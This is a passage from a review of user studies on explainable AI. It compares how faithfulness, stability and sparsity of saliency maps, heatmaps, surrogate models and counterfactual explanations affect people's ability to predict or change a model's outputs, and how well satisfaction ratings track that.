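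P(choosing a set) ∝ P(learner gives the classifier's answer | photograph, set)

"Helpful" sets gave the learner more than an 80% chance of reaching that answer, while for "random" sets the chance ranged from 0 to 100%. The program used the same principle to make the saliency maps. It covered each photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier more confident in the label. The 2022 experiment also used maps of this kind.

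The 631 participants each made predictions for 150 photographs, without feedback. The classifier had misclassified 100 of the photographs. The table compares participants who saw no explanation with those who saw both maps and helpful examples.

| Photographs | Correct predictions without explanations | Correct predictions with maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
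| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall gain depends on how often the classifier was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would make people's guesses less accurate overall for any classifier that was right more than about 64% of the time. Explanations could still be worthwhile if missing a mistake does more harm than doubting a correct answer.

People predicted the classifier better on familiar categories when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. This is further evidence of belief projection, as it suggests they assumed the classifier shared their judgement. Saliency maps weakened both effects of familiarity and accounted for the improvement in spotting mistakes. Adding examples made no significant difference on average. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it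 was wrong.

The simulated learner had the same weakness. Its chance of reaching the classifier's answer predicted people's success when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong, which is when belief projection does the most harm. This is possibly because the learner was a version of ResNet-50, and images that lead such a network to a strange mistake may not lead a person to expect one.

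Yang and colleagues also showed 74 people a photograph with its label and two pairs of example images, and asked which pair had influenced the classifier more. People chose helpful pairs over random ones 53% of the time, and over deliberately misleading ones 64% of the time. But Yang and colleagues had used Bayesian Teaching to select the pairs for their effect on a simulated learner, not for their influence on the classifier. The results are therefore not evidence that people can tell which images influenced the classifier. People may just favour examples that represent a label well.

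## Time series explanations at four levels of correctness

Experiments with photographs are open to guesswork and belief projection. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using curves that meant nothing to their participants. They also controlled faithfulness, which they call correctness, more finely than earlier experimenters, who had compared right explanations with wrong ones. They set correctness at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, then measured how well participants could predict an AI's decisions and what they thought of the explanations.

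### Curves with a hidden peak or valley

Each curve was a time series, meaning a sequence of values in order, like hourly temperature readings. Baer and colleagues built it from two parts:

curve = random walk + feature

The random walk moves up or down by a small random amount at each of 200 points. The feature is a peak if the curve belongs to Class A and a valley if it belongs to Class B. It covers 30 of the 200 points, at a random position, and is zero everywhere else. The random walk also has peaks and valleys of similar size, so a curve may contain several of each, but only the added peak or valley determines the class.

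Participants saw a heatmap over the curve, which they took to show what the AI had relied on. Baer and colleagues did not use an AI, but presented each curve's true class as the AI's decision, so they knew that the decision depended only on those 30 points. A fully correct heatmap highlighted this stretch, with random noise and smoothing to make it look like the output of a real attribution method. To make less correct heatmaps, they shifted the highlighted stretch left or right by roughly 5, 9 or 14 points, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. The colours, the noise and the length of the highlighted stretch stayed the same, so participants could not tell how correct a heatmap was from its general appearance.

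Participants had to look at the curve under the highlighting and work out that a peak there meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. They could not rely on prior knowledge, because nobody has expectations about "Class A" curves and the axes had no labels. They also could not tell the class from the heatmap alone, because the feature's position was unrelated to its class.

Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 training curves, seeing the right answer after each prediction, and then on 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmaps stayed on the screen throughout. Each class made up half of the curves, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

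### How well people predicted the AI

| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy on test curves | Standard deviation (points) | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a drop of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20 curves, would be large enough to matter. Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and they could rule out a drop of 10 points.

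They interpret these results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. But accuracy may have stopped falling because it was already close to chance. At 70% correctness, people were within 5 percentage points of guessing, so accuracy could not have dropped by another 10 unless the heatmaps had led people to choose the wrong class. Between 100% and 70% correctness, two equal cuts in correctness lowered accuracy by 6.6 and 8.1 percentage points, which looks as much like a steady decline as a threshold. An easier task, on which people did well even with 70% correct heatmaps, would be a better test. The results do show that a fairly small error can make an explanation much less useful. Moving the highlighting by 9 data points on a 200-point curve removed about three-quarters of people's advantage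 over guessing.

At 100% correctness, participants' scores formed two clusters, one near chance and one much higher. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, which someone guessing would manage about once in 170 attempts. Nobody in the 70% or 55% groups got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

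More than half of the people with fully correct heatmaps did not reach 16, and Baer and colleagues cannot say why. Some participants may have misunderstood what the heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting (for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas") and not the curve.

Some people who predicted accurately named the wrong rule. Of the 23 best predictors at 100% correctness, 12 correctly described peaks or valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the experiment included the curve's overall trend and how much it varied. Baer and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to match shapes to classes without correctly understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words. At 85% correctness, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule scored below 16.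 Someone who knows the rule can still make mistakes when the highlighting partly misses the feature. Some of these mismatches may also arise because short written answers are hard to classify. Two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of them.

### How people rated the explanations

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Average ratings fell somewhat as correctness fell. The share of participants who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% at 100% correctness, 40% at 70% and 37% at 55%. Participants could not see how correct their heatmaps were, but they learned from feedback during training how often they themselves were wrong, which may have lowered their ratings.

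Ratings fell much less than performance. In the two lowest groups, hardly anyone could reliably predict the AI, yet well over a third felt they understood it. With about 50 people in each group, the difference between 59% and 40% is only borderline statistically significant.

Individual ratings did not reliably indicate individual understanding. At 100% correctness, the correlations between the five ratings and prediction accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At the other levels they were mostly near zero, with a maximum of 0.25. Even at 100%, the link appeared mainly among people who predicted well. Among those who scored below 16, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10.

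The weak correlations were partly unavoidable. When people guess on 20 curves, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The standard deviations at 70% and 55% correctness were only slightly larger, so most of the differences between people in those groups were probably luck, which no questionnaire could detect. The 85% group provides better evidence because its scores varied much more than luck would explain. Most of its correlations were still near zero, but a correlation based on 51 people has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction, and Baer and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance.

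The group and individual results are compatible. A designer who compared average ratings at 100% and 55% correctness would probably have chosen the more faithful heatmaps. But a manager who used the same ratings to judge which employees understood the AI would often have been wrong.

### Earlier comparisons of real explanation methods

Before this experiment, researchers had mostly studied the question by comparing existing explanation methods. They scored each method's explanations automatically, measured how well people performed with them, and found little sign that the two were correlated.

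Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Some participants saw saliency maps from one of two methods, Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation. The maps' automatic scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on photographs of varied subjects, and at −0.12 to 0.07 in every other case. However, the scores measured how well the highlighting matched a box that a person had drawn around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

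The same experiment had a control condition that is more informative about faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues gave some people maps from a separate program that picks out the most noticeable object in a photograph and ignores the classifier. On photographs of varied subjects, these people were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM, 73.9% for Extremal Perturbation and 72.4% for no map. On photographs of dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation (56.7%) than with the maps that ignored the classifier (61.7%). So maps with no connection to the classifier were about as good for this task as real ones, or better. Participants could look at the object for themselves, as they could in Chu and colleagues' experiment with faces.

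Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used forward simulation, which depends more directly on understanding the model. They compared six attribution methods on three tasks, with about 240 people in each task after screening. Participants studied 15 photographs with the classifier's decisions, in three sessions, and predicted its decisions on new photographs after each session. Most also saw saliency maps while studying. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the tests, in case a map gave away the classifier's answer. They calculated how useful a method was by comparing people who had learned with its maps and people who had learned without any:

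utility = accuracy after learning with maps / accuracy after learning without maps

A utility above 1 means the maps helped. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, Grad-CAM's utility averaged 1.34 over the three sessions. For a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families, the best methods reached 1.13. For a classifier that often confused two species of fox, no method helped significantly. Colin and colleagues then measured each method's faithfulness with a deletion test and found that it was only weakly related to utility, and if anything negatively.

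They suspect that saliency maps fail when people need to know what matters in the highlighted area, as well as where to look. For example, a map that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether the classifier relies on their shape or colour. Baer and colleagues' results fit this idea, because many people who saw fully correct heatmaps knew where to look but did not work out what to look for.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) also measured satisfaction. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 image categories, participants estimated how often a classifier was right and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

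Average satisfaction was almost the same for all three methods, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.87 out of 5, but people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Grad-CAM was significantly better than both of the others. So readers could not tell from the satisfaction ratings which method was most useful or most faithful. No method was clearly the most faithful, though, because Guided Backpropagation did best on two of the faithfulness measures and Grad-CAM on the third.

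Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates for categories whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of the three methods. But on each of the other two faithfulness measures, better scores went with worse estimates for one method. These results are hard to interpret because there were only 12 categories, and the analysis did not allow for some being harder than others for unrelated reasons.

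In all of these comparisons, the methods differed in appearance as well as in faithfulness. For example, Kares and colleagues always showed the original photograph above the map, but they laid Grad-CAM's map over a clear copy of the photograph and LIME's over a faint one, and showed Guided Backpropagation's on its own. They acknowledge that this may have made Grad-CAM easier to use. Baer and colleagues add that the differences in faithfulness scores were often small, perhaps too small to affect people's performance.

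Their own design addresses these problems, since the heatmaps looked alike, the differences in correctness were large and people could not rely on recognising an object. The results show that faithfulness can affect how well people predict a model, which the earlier studies could neither establish nor rule out. The earlier results still matter to anyone choosing between real methods, because they suggest that the standard scores are a poor guide to which method will help people most.

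Nobody knows where real explanation methods would fall on Baer and colleagues' scale. Sliding one highlighted block along a curve creates an artificial error, whereas a real method might scatter importance over the whole input or consistently favour one kind of feature. The scale also measures overlap with a known feature, which researchers cannot convert into a deletion score. The AI's rule was simpler than those of most real systems. Results for heatmaps on curves may not apply to explanations in words.

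The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the near-chance scores at 70% and 55% could mean that these heatmaps were useless or that they distracted people from something they might otherwise have noticed. Colin and colleagues included such a group, along with one that saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the classifier. They concluded, on slight evidence, that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and the systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) repeats the finding. The unrelated maps had a utility of 0.95 for the huskies and wolves and 0.94 for the foxes, but 1.02 for the leaves.

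### Whether automatic scores predict ratings

Two studies from 2026 compared automatic scores with people's ratings of individual explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases such as credit applications and possibly fraudulent payments. Participants saw a model's risk score and, in most cases, a bar chart of feature attributions, and they recorded 3,735 reviews. The attributions came from eight versions of the game-theory rule behind SHAP. Each version calculates a feature's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without that feature, but the versions differ in what they substitute for the missing feature.

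None of the eight versions significantly improved people's decisions, but several made people more confident in those decisions. Versions with better faithfulness scores did not get higher clarity ratings or make people more confident. The two with the best faithfulness scores had the worst clarity ratings. One, which replaces missing features with zero, did best on a deletion test, and the odds that people would call its explanations clear were 43% lower than average. The other did best on an insertion test, which adds features back in order of importance, and the odds for its explanations were 32% lower than average.

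These results suggest that someone who chose between versions by clarity would have rejected the most faithful ones, at least as these tests measure faithfulness. But Colin and colleagues point out that deletion tests favour methods that fill in missing features the same way the test does, so the version that uses zeros may have had an unfair advantage. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also caution that results may differ for images and text.

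In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that describe how a case would have to change for the model to classify it differently. For example, a model might have classed a poisonous mushroom as edible if it had smelled different. The 167 participants rated 85 of these explanations on qualities such as plausibility, detail and how satisfying they were. Of seven automatic scores, only one correlated significantly with the combined ratings (0.31), and the other correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. That score measures whether the altered case resembles real examples of the new class, which has more to do with plausibility than faithfulness.

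People's preferences also depended on the subject. They preferred explanations with fewer changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones for a model that predicted obesity from people's habits. Every explanation in Liedeker and colleagues' study described a change that did alter the model's prediction, so all of them were faithful in that basic sense. The study therefore could not test whether people would rate unfaithful explanations lower.

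## Using imperfect explanations to reach a goal with a model

Liedeker and colleagues had people rate explanations of how to change a model's decision, but did not have them act on the explanations. People often want explanations so that they can act on them. Someone whose loan application a model has refused mainly wants to know what to change before applying again. Subhash and colleagues argue that this person needs a reasonably short list with no false positives, because each change on it should work. A scientist studying a model's predictions of protein interactions may accept some false positives, which experts can weed out, but would not want to miss a real discovery. An explanation that is too inaccurate for one purpose could therefore be good enough for another.

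### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to edit hotel reviews to change a classifier's verdict on whether they were genuine or fake. People judge this correctly only about 60% of the time, so participants had few firm expectations about what would affect the verdict. One classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, and it was right on 87.8% of reviews. The other was BERT, a neural language model that also takes context into account, and it was right on 89.8%.

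For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's verdict. They then saw the actual verdict and the classifier's confidence in it, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence, which updated as they edited. They could reword the review or change incidental details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not change the experience it described. While editing the 20 training reviews, most groups saw highlighting on the words that an explanation method scored as important. A test review without highlighting followed every two training reviews, and participants had to rely on what they had learned to edit it.

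The 173 participants formed seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the logistic regression, one without highlighting and one with highlighting based on the model's word weights. The other five worked with BERT. One of these saw no highlighting, and two saw local explanations, which each describe a single prediction. The local methods were integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a small linear model to BERT's behaviour on slightly altered copies of the review.

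The last two groups saw highlighting from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other hotel reviews. During its training phase, one of these groups also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Verdicts changed in training | Verdicts changed in test | Average fall in confidence in test (points) |
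|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Surrogate's word weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Surrogate's word weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

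The logistic regression's weights are a completely faithful account of how it scores words. They helped a great deal while people could see them, but much less in the test afterwards, where they increased the fall in the model's confidence by about 3 points and people changed hardly any more of its verdicts. Arora and colleagues call the 3-point increase statistically significant, although their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0.

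With BERT, neither local method helped significantly in the test. Compared with no highlighting, LIME reduced the fall in confidence by an estimated 2.9 points, and integrated gradients increased it by 1.0. The surrogate's highlighting increased it by 5.0 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 10.7. Only highlighting combined with the word list clearly helped, increasing the fall by 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9) and the share of changed verdicts by 18.7 percentage points.

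Participants followed LIME's highlighting more closely than any other method's but gained the least from it. With LIME, 57% of first deletions and 67% of first substitutions were on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% if participants had chosen words at random. Editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words that integrated gradients or the surrogate highlighted.

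### Why an approximate explanation can be more useful

The surrogate gave the same verdict as BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, which also supplied its training data. Even when the verdicts matched, the surrogate may sometimes have relied on different words from BERT. But changing the words it identified lowered BERT's confidence, which suggests that those words matter to BERT. Arora and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of LIME or integrated gradients, so the experiment does not show that a less faithful explanation beat more faithful ones.

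Lim points out that the study did not establish why the local explanations failed. They probably gave people too little that they could reuse. Suppose that "Friday" adds 2 points to a restaurant review's score if the review mentions food, and 1 point if it doesn't. A local explanation can give the exact figure for the review on the screen. A linear surrogate trained on equal numbers of both kinds would give "Friday" a weight of about 1.5, which is wrong for every review. But the surrogate would still help someone who wants to raise a score, because they only need to know that adding "Friday" raises it. It would be useless if "Friday" raised some scores and lowered others by the same amount, because the weight would then be close to zero. BERT seems to have treated words in hotel reviews consistently enough for a list of words to work.

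People find it hard to build such rules from local explanations. Lim's team had students use explanations to predict an AI's verdicts on wines, then hid the explanations. The students tried to recall scores from earlier cases. One remembered that a pH of 3.9 had received a very negative score, and guessed that the next wine's pH would count for less. Without the surrogate's list, participants in the hotel experiment would have had to do something similar for hundreds of words.

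The list also contained words that were not in the review, so it could suggest words to add, whereas highlighting can only mark words to delete or replace. In the test, about 18% of the insertions made by people who had seen the list contained one of its words. Because BERT's confidence updated after each edit, people could see when a suggestion was bad and undo it, losing only a few seconds.

Arora and colleagues gave a word list only to people who saw the surrogate's highlighting, so they can't separate the value of the surrogate from that of a list. A list compiled from LIME scores over thousands of reviews or from the logistic regression's largest weights might have worked too.

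No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the model's verdict, not even the one that helped them most with editing. To guess the verdict, people have to weigh all the words, whereas they can lower the model's confidence by finding one or two that matter. Arora and colleagues chose the editing task for this reason, arguing that people may learn a few associations without understanding how the model combines them.

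Making an explanation global usually makes it less faithful. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that a surrogate of a given complexity can match a model more closely if it covers fewer inputs, as local methods do. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), participants understood global explanations less well on average than local ones, but a considerable number preferred the longer, global ones even when they did not fully understand them.

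Local explanations can help when people can refer to them. *Best of both worlds* (2021) tested explanations based on concepts, such as a ball in a picture, on 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Those who had both a global explanation of the model and a local explanation for each image performed significantly better than those who had only the global one. They did not have to remember the local explanations or apply them to new cases.

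### Feeling able to change the outcome

Arora and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the explanations. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) collected both ratings and test answers from 400 people in France, who imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group of 100 saw no explanation. A second saw a points table showing how a simple algorithm scored each part of the application. The other two groups saw explanations of a neural network. One was shown the importance of each feature, calculated with the Shapley method behind SHAP, and the other was shown counterfactual explanations, which gave the loan amount and the duration at which the network would have approved the loan.

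Participants first rated whether they had the means to change their application and obtain the loan. They then answered two questions about how to change it, followed by two about the effect of other changes, such as having had more loans approved in the past.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the outcome (1–7) | Correct answers on how to change it (out of 2) | Correct answers on other changes (out of 2) |
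|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People who saw the Shapley explanation felt significantly more able to change the outcome than people with no explanation, but were not significantly better at it. John-Mathews suggests that feature importance makes people think they know enough, although it does not show them how other values would change the outcome. Even a faithful explanation can have this effect, because an accurate statement that the loan amount counted heavily against an applicant does not show whether to ask for more or less. Here the right answer was to ask for more, €3,500 instead of €1,500, which few people would guess.

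Counterfactual explanations helped people change the outcome, as expected, since they gave the required amount and duration. But people who saw them were significantly worse than people with no explanation at predicting the effect of other changes. John-Mathews thinks the two numbers drew attention away from everything else. The points table did best on both tests, but it described a different, simpler algorithm, so part of its advantage may come from the algorithm rather than the explanation. John-Mathews chose an application for which the two algorithms gave the same feature importances, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

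Ratings also failed to match performance in the Alien Zoo, a game in which players choose combinations of five plants to feed a pack of aliens. Good combinations make the pack grow. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced the game, found that counterfactual explanations helped players, and recommended that researchers use interactive tasks with a goal. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) then used the game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* to compare two kinds of counterfactual. After every two rounds, players saw how different choices would have led to better results. One group saw the smallest change that would have worked. The other group saw only combinations from the model's training data, which computer scientists regard as more plausible suggestions.

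Kuhl and colleagues expected the second kind to work better, but among the 74 players they analysed, those who saw the smallest changes had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for helpfulness (3.70 and 3.64 out of 5) and usability (3.78 and 3.61), and were about equally good at identifying which plants mattered. With so few players, there could be a modest difference in ratings that the study didn't detect. Both kinds of suggestion describe changes that alter the model's output, so the experiment tests whether ratings track usefulness, not whether they track faithfulness.

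### Different tasks, different explanations

These experiments compared explanation methods that differ in several ways at once. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) instead built explanations with particular properties. Their participants treated fictional aliens with the help of an "alien researcher", whose advice was a feature attribution with one weight for each of the alien's measurements. The weights were faithful, sparse (mostly zero), stable, or both sparse and stable, and each type was as faithful as its other properties allowed.

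They measured instability, which they call a lack of robustness, with a formula:

instability = max ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x is one alien's measurements and w is the weights in its explanation, while x′ and w′ belong to another alien within a set distance of the first. The score is the largest difference in weights relative to the difference in measurements. The stable explanations used the same weights for every alien, so they scored 0.

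Participants did one of three tasks. In the forbidden-features task, they decided whether a doctor had illegally used an alien's glow in a diagnosis. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. In the forward-simulation task, they predicted whether the diagnosis would be "healthy" or "sick". One version of this task had a time limit.

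Before recruiting anyone, Nofshin and colleagues ran the tasks on simulated users, which were decision trees limited to two questions per case and trained on ten examples. To imitate people under time pressure, they gave some trees a total based on only the two largest weights. They tried 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, then chose four that showed clear differences and tested them with real people. Of the 287 people they recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten for each type of explanation in each task. Participants studied ten cases with the correct answers, then judged 30 new ones.

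| Task | Best for simulated users | Result for all participants | Result for the better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful beat all other types | Same |
| Counterfactual | Stable | Stable beat sparse | Stable beat all other types |
| Forward simulation | Faithful or sparse | Faithful beat sparse and stable | Faithful beat both stable types |
| Forward simulation with a time limit | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

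Of the 17 differences that the simulated users predicted, 7 held among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half. The second figure deserves less weight, because it comes from groups of about five people selected for their high scores. As in Baer and colleagues' experiment, many participants did no better than guessing, while others were nearly perfect. Nofshin and colleagues also chose models and test cases that were likely to reveal differences. Their results show that the best property can depend on the task, but not how often it does in practice.

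In the forbidden-features task, the explanation types that were not built for faithfulness were very unfaithful. A weighted sum of the measurements gave the wrong diagnosis for about 5% of aliens with the faithful weights, and for 41–45% with the others. Sparse explanations kept only the two largest weights, so they left out glow in cases where it had a small influence. Stable explanations gave glow the same weight every time, so people could not use them to tell which doctors had used it. With faithful explanations, people only had to check whether the weight for glow was zero.

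Forward simulation took more arithmetic. One alien had a temperature of 90, a glow of 40, an antenna length of 20 and a hearing score of 100, with weights of −0.13, −1, 0.6 and 0.5. The total was −11.7 − 40 + 12 + 50 = 10.3, and a positive total meant "healthy". A sparse explanation with weights for only glow and hearing would give the same diagnosis with half the multiplications (−40 + 50 = 10). For this model, sparse explanations were about as faithful as full ones, so Nofshin and colleagues expected them to help people with little time, but the evidence from real participants is weak.

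### When faithful explanations are erratic

In the counterfactual task, the explanations that scored best on faithfulness were also erratic, and this made them misleading. Each measurement x contributed the following to the alien's risk score:

contribution = wx + 5 sin(20x)

The first part is a steady trend and the second is a small, rapid wave. The slope at any point is w + 100 cos(20x), so for a measurement with a trend of w = 20 it varies between −80 and 120. The faithful explanations roughly followed this slope, so their weights could change sign between similar aliens. The stable explanations gave the trend. On one screen shown to participants, a measurement fell by 15. With w = 20, the trend lowers the risk score by 300, while the wave can raise or lower it by no more than 10. The trend therefore gives the right answer even though the slope at the starting point may not.

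Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness very close to each alien, where the stable explanations had about seven times the error of the faithful ones. But for a change of 15, the stable explanations described the model better. The faithful explanations were faithful over the wrong range for the task, so the result doesn't show people doing well with unfaithful explanations. Similarly, in the hotel experiment, a description of BERT's general behaviour was more useful than a description of its behaviour around one review.

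Subhash and colleagues warn that people often assume an explanation for one input also applies to similar inputs, which is a mistake if the explanation is erratic. The assumption is safe when explanations are stable. Several participants who saw stable explanations wrote down general rules, such as that a higher pulse lowers the risk, and did well without mentioning the explanations. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that unchanging explanations were easy to ignore, which left people free to study the examples. But people may also have learned the rules from the explanations and then no longer needed them.

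### How far simulated users can replace people

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trained algorithms to stand in for people to reduce the cost of user studies. More recently, *ConSim* (2025) used language models in this role to compare explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people, but it stresses that they do not replace human studies.

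A language model can also do the task without using the explanation, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict a text classifier's outputs, using test sets in which half of those outputs were wrong, so a model that always gave the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and explanations improved this only slightly. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation revealed the hidden names. Nofshin and colleagues' decision trees had no information about alien medicine, so they could not use background knowledge in place of the explanation.

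### Ratings that followed faithfulness

At the end of the alien study, participants rated the advice on a seven-point scale. Faithful explanations scored highest on the statement that the advice "provides accurate information about how measurements affect alien health", stable ones on a statement that it did not change much, and sparse ones on a statement that it narrowed down the measurements to look at. So perceived faithfulness largely followed measured faithfulness in this study.

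The agreement on stability and sparsity is unsurprising, because anyone can see whether the weights change or are mostly zero. Faithfulness is harder to see, but the study made it easier than usual. Participants could check the advice against ten cases with correct answers, and the faithful and unfaithful explanations differed greatly. One person with sparse explanations complained that the researcher "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". Participants also had no beliefs about alien health that could make a wrong explanation look sensible, and they had all shown that they could read the weights. Finally, the statement was directly about accuracy, unlike the items in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

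The ratings may partly reflect how useful people found the advice. Participants also rated faithful explanations highly on narrowing down the measurements, although these explanations gave nearly every measurement a weight. Nofshin and colleagues think participants may have read the statement about narrowing down as a question about general usefulness. If so, they may have read the statement about accuracy the same way.

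The counterfactual task could help settle this, because the explanations with the best faithfulness scores were not the most useful there. If people still rated those explanations as the most accurate, they would be responding to something other than usefulness. Nofshin and colleagues report ratings by type of explanation rather than by task, so their results don't settle this. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which explanations that changed when a model was updated affected how accurate and consistent people thought the model was.

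## Satisfaction and performance in chess puzzles and map navigation

The participants who rated the alien researcher's advice could check it against ten solved cases, which may be why their ratings tracked faithfulness. If so, ratings should be more informative whenever readers can check an explanation against its consequences, such as whether a route leads to its destination. Experiments with chess puzzles, pension choices, maps and a video game help test this idea. Some compared informative explanations with placebic (empty) ones.

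### Where placebic explanations come from

The term comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a university library and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

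| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with a placebic reason | Agreed with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Large | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit if the request comes with any reason at all, and consider the reason only when the favour takes some effort. A difference of five people is weak evidence for this. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that across both sizes of favour the placebic reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. He adds that Folkes (1985) did not reproduce the result in later photocopier experiments with somewhat different wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim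 than the popular one that any reason works as well as a good one.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the details to work out calories and nutritional values, and saw the app's certainty in each recommendation.

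Only two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw the fuller ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The placebic text had a little content, though, because it promised the best result from the recommended meal, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result. The app was also a mock-up, so even the fuller, "real" explanations described no actual algorithm, and the experiment compared detailed explanations with vague ones rather than faithful with unfaithful ones.

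Eiband and colleagues recommended that researchers compare explanations with both a placebic version and no explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models instead of people. They report that written explanations of energy forecasts made the models more confident but no more accurate, and that the presence of text mattered more than its content. People may react differently to empty text.

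A placebic explanation is usually true but tells the reader nothing new. It differs from an unfaithful explanation, such as Spillner and colleagues' bogus reasons for Eurovision results, which made specific claims with no basis in any model.

### Chess puzzles

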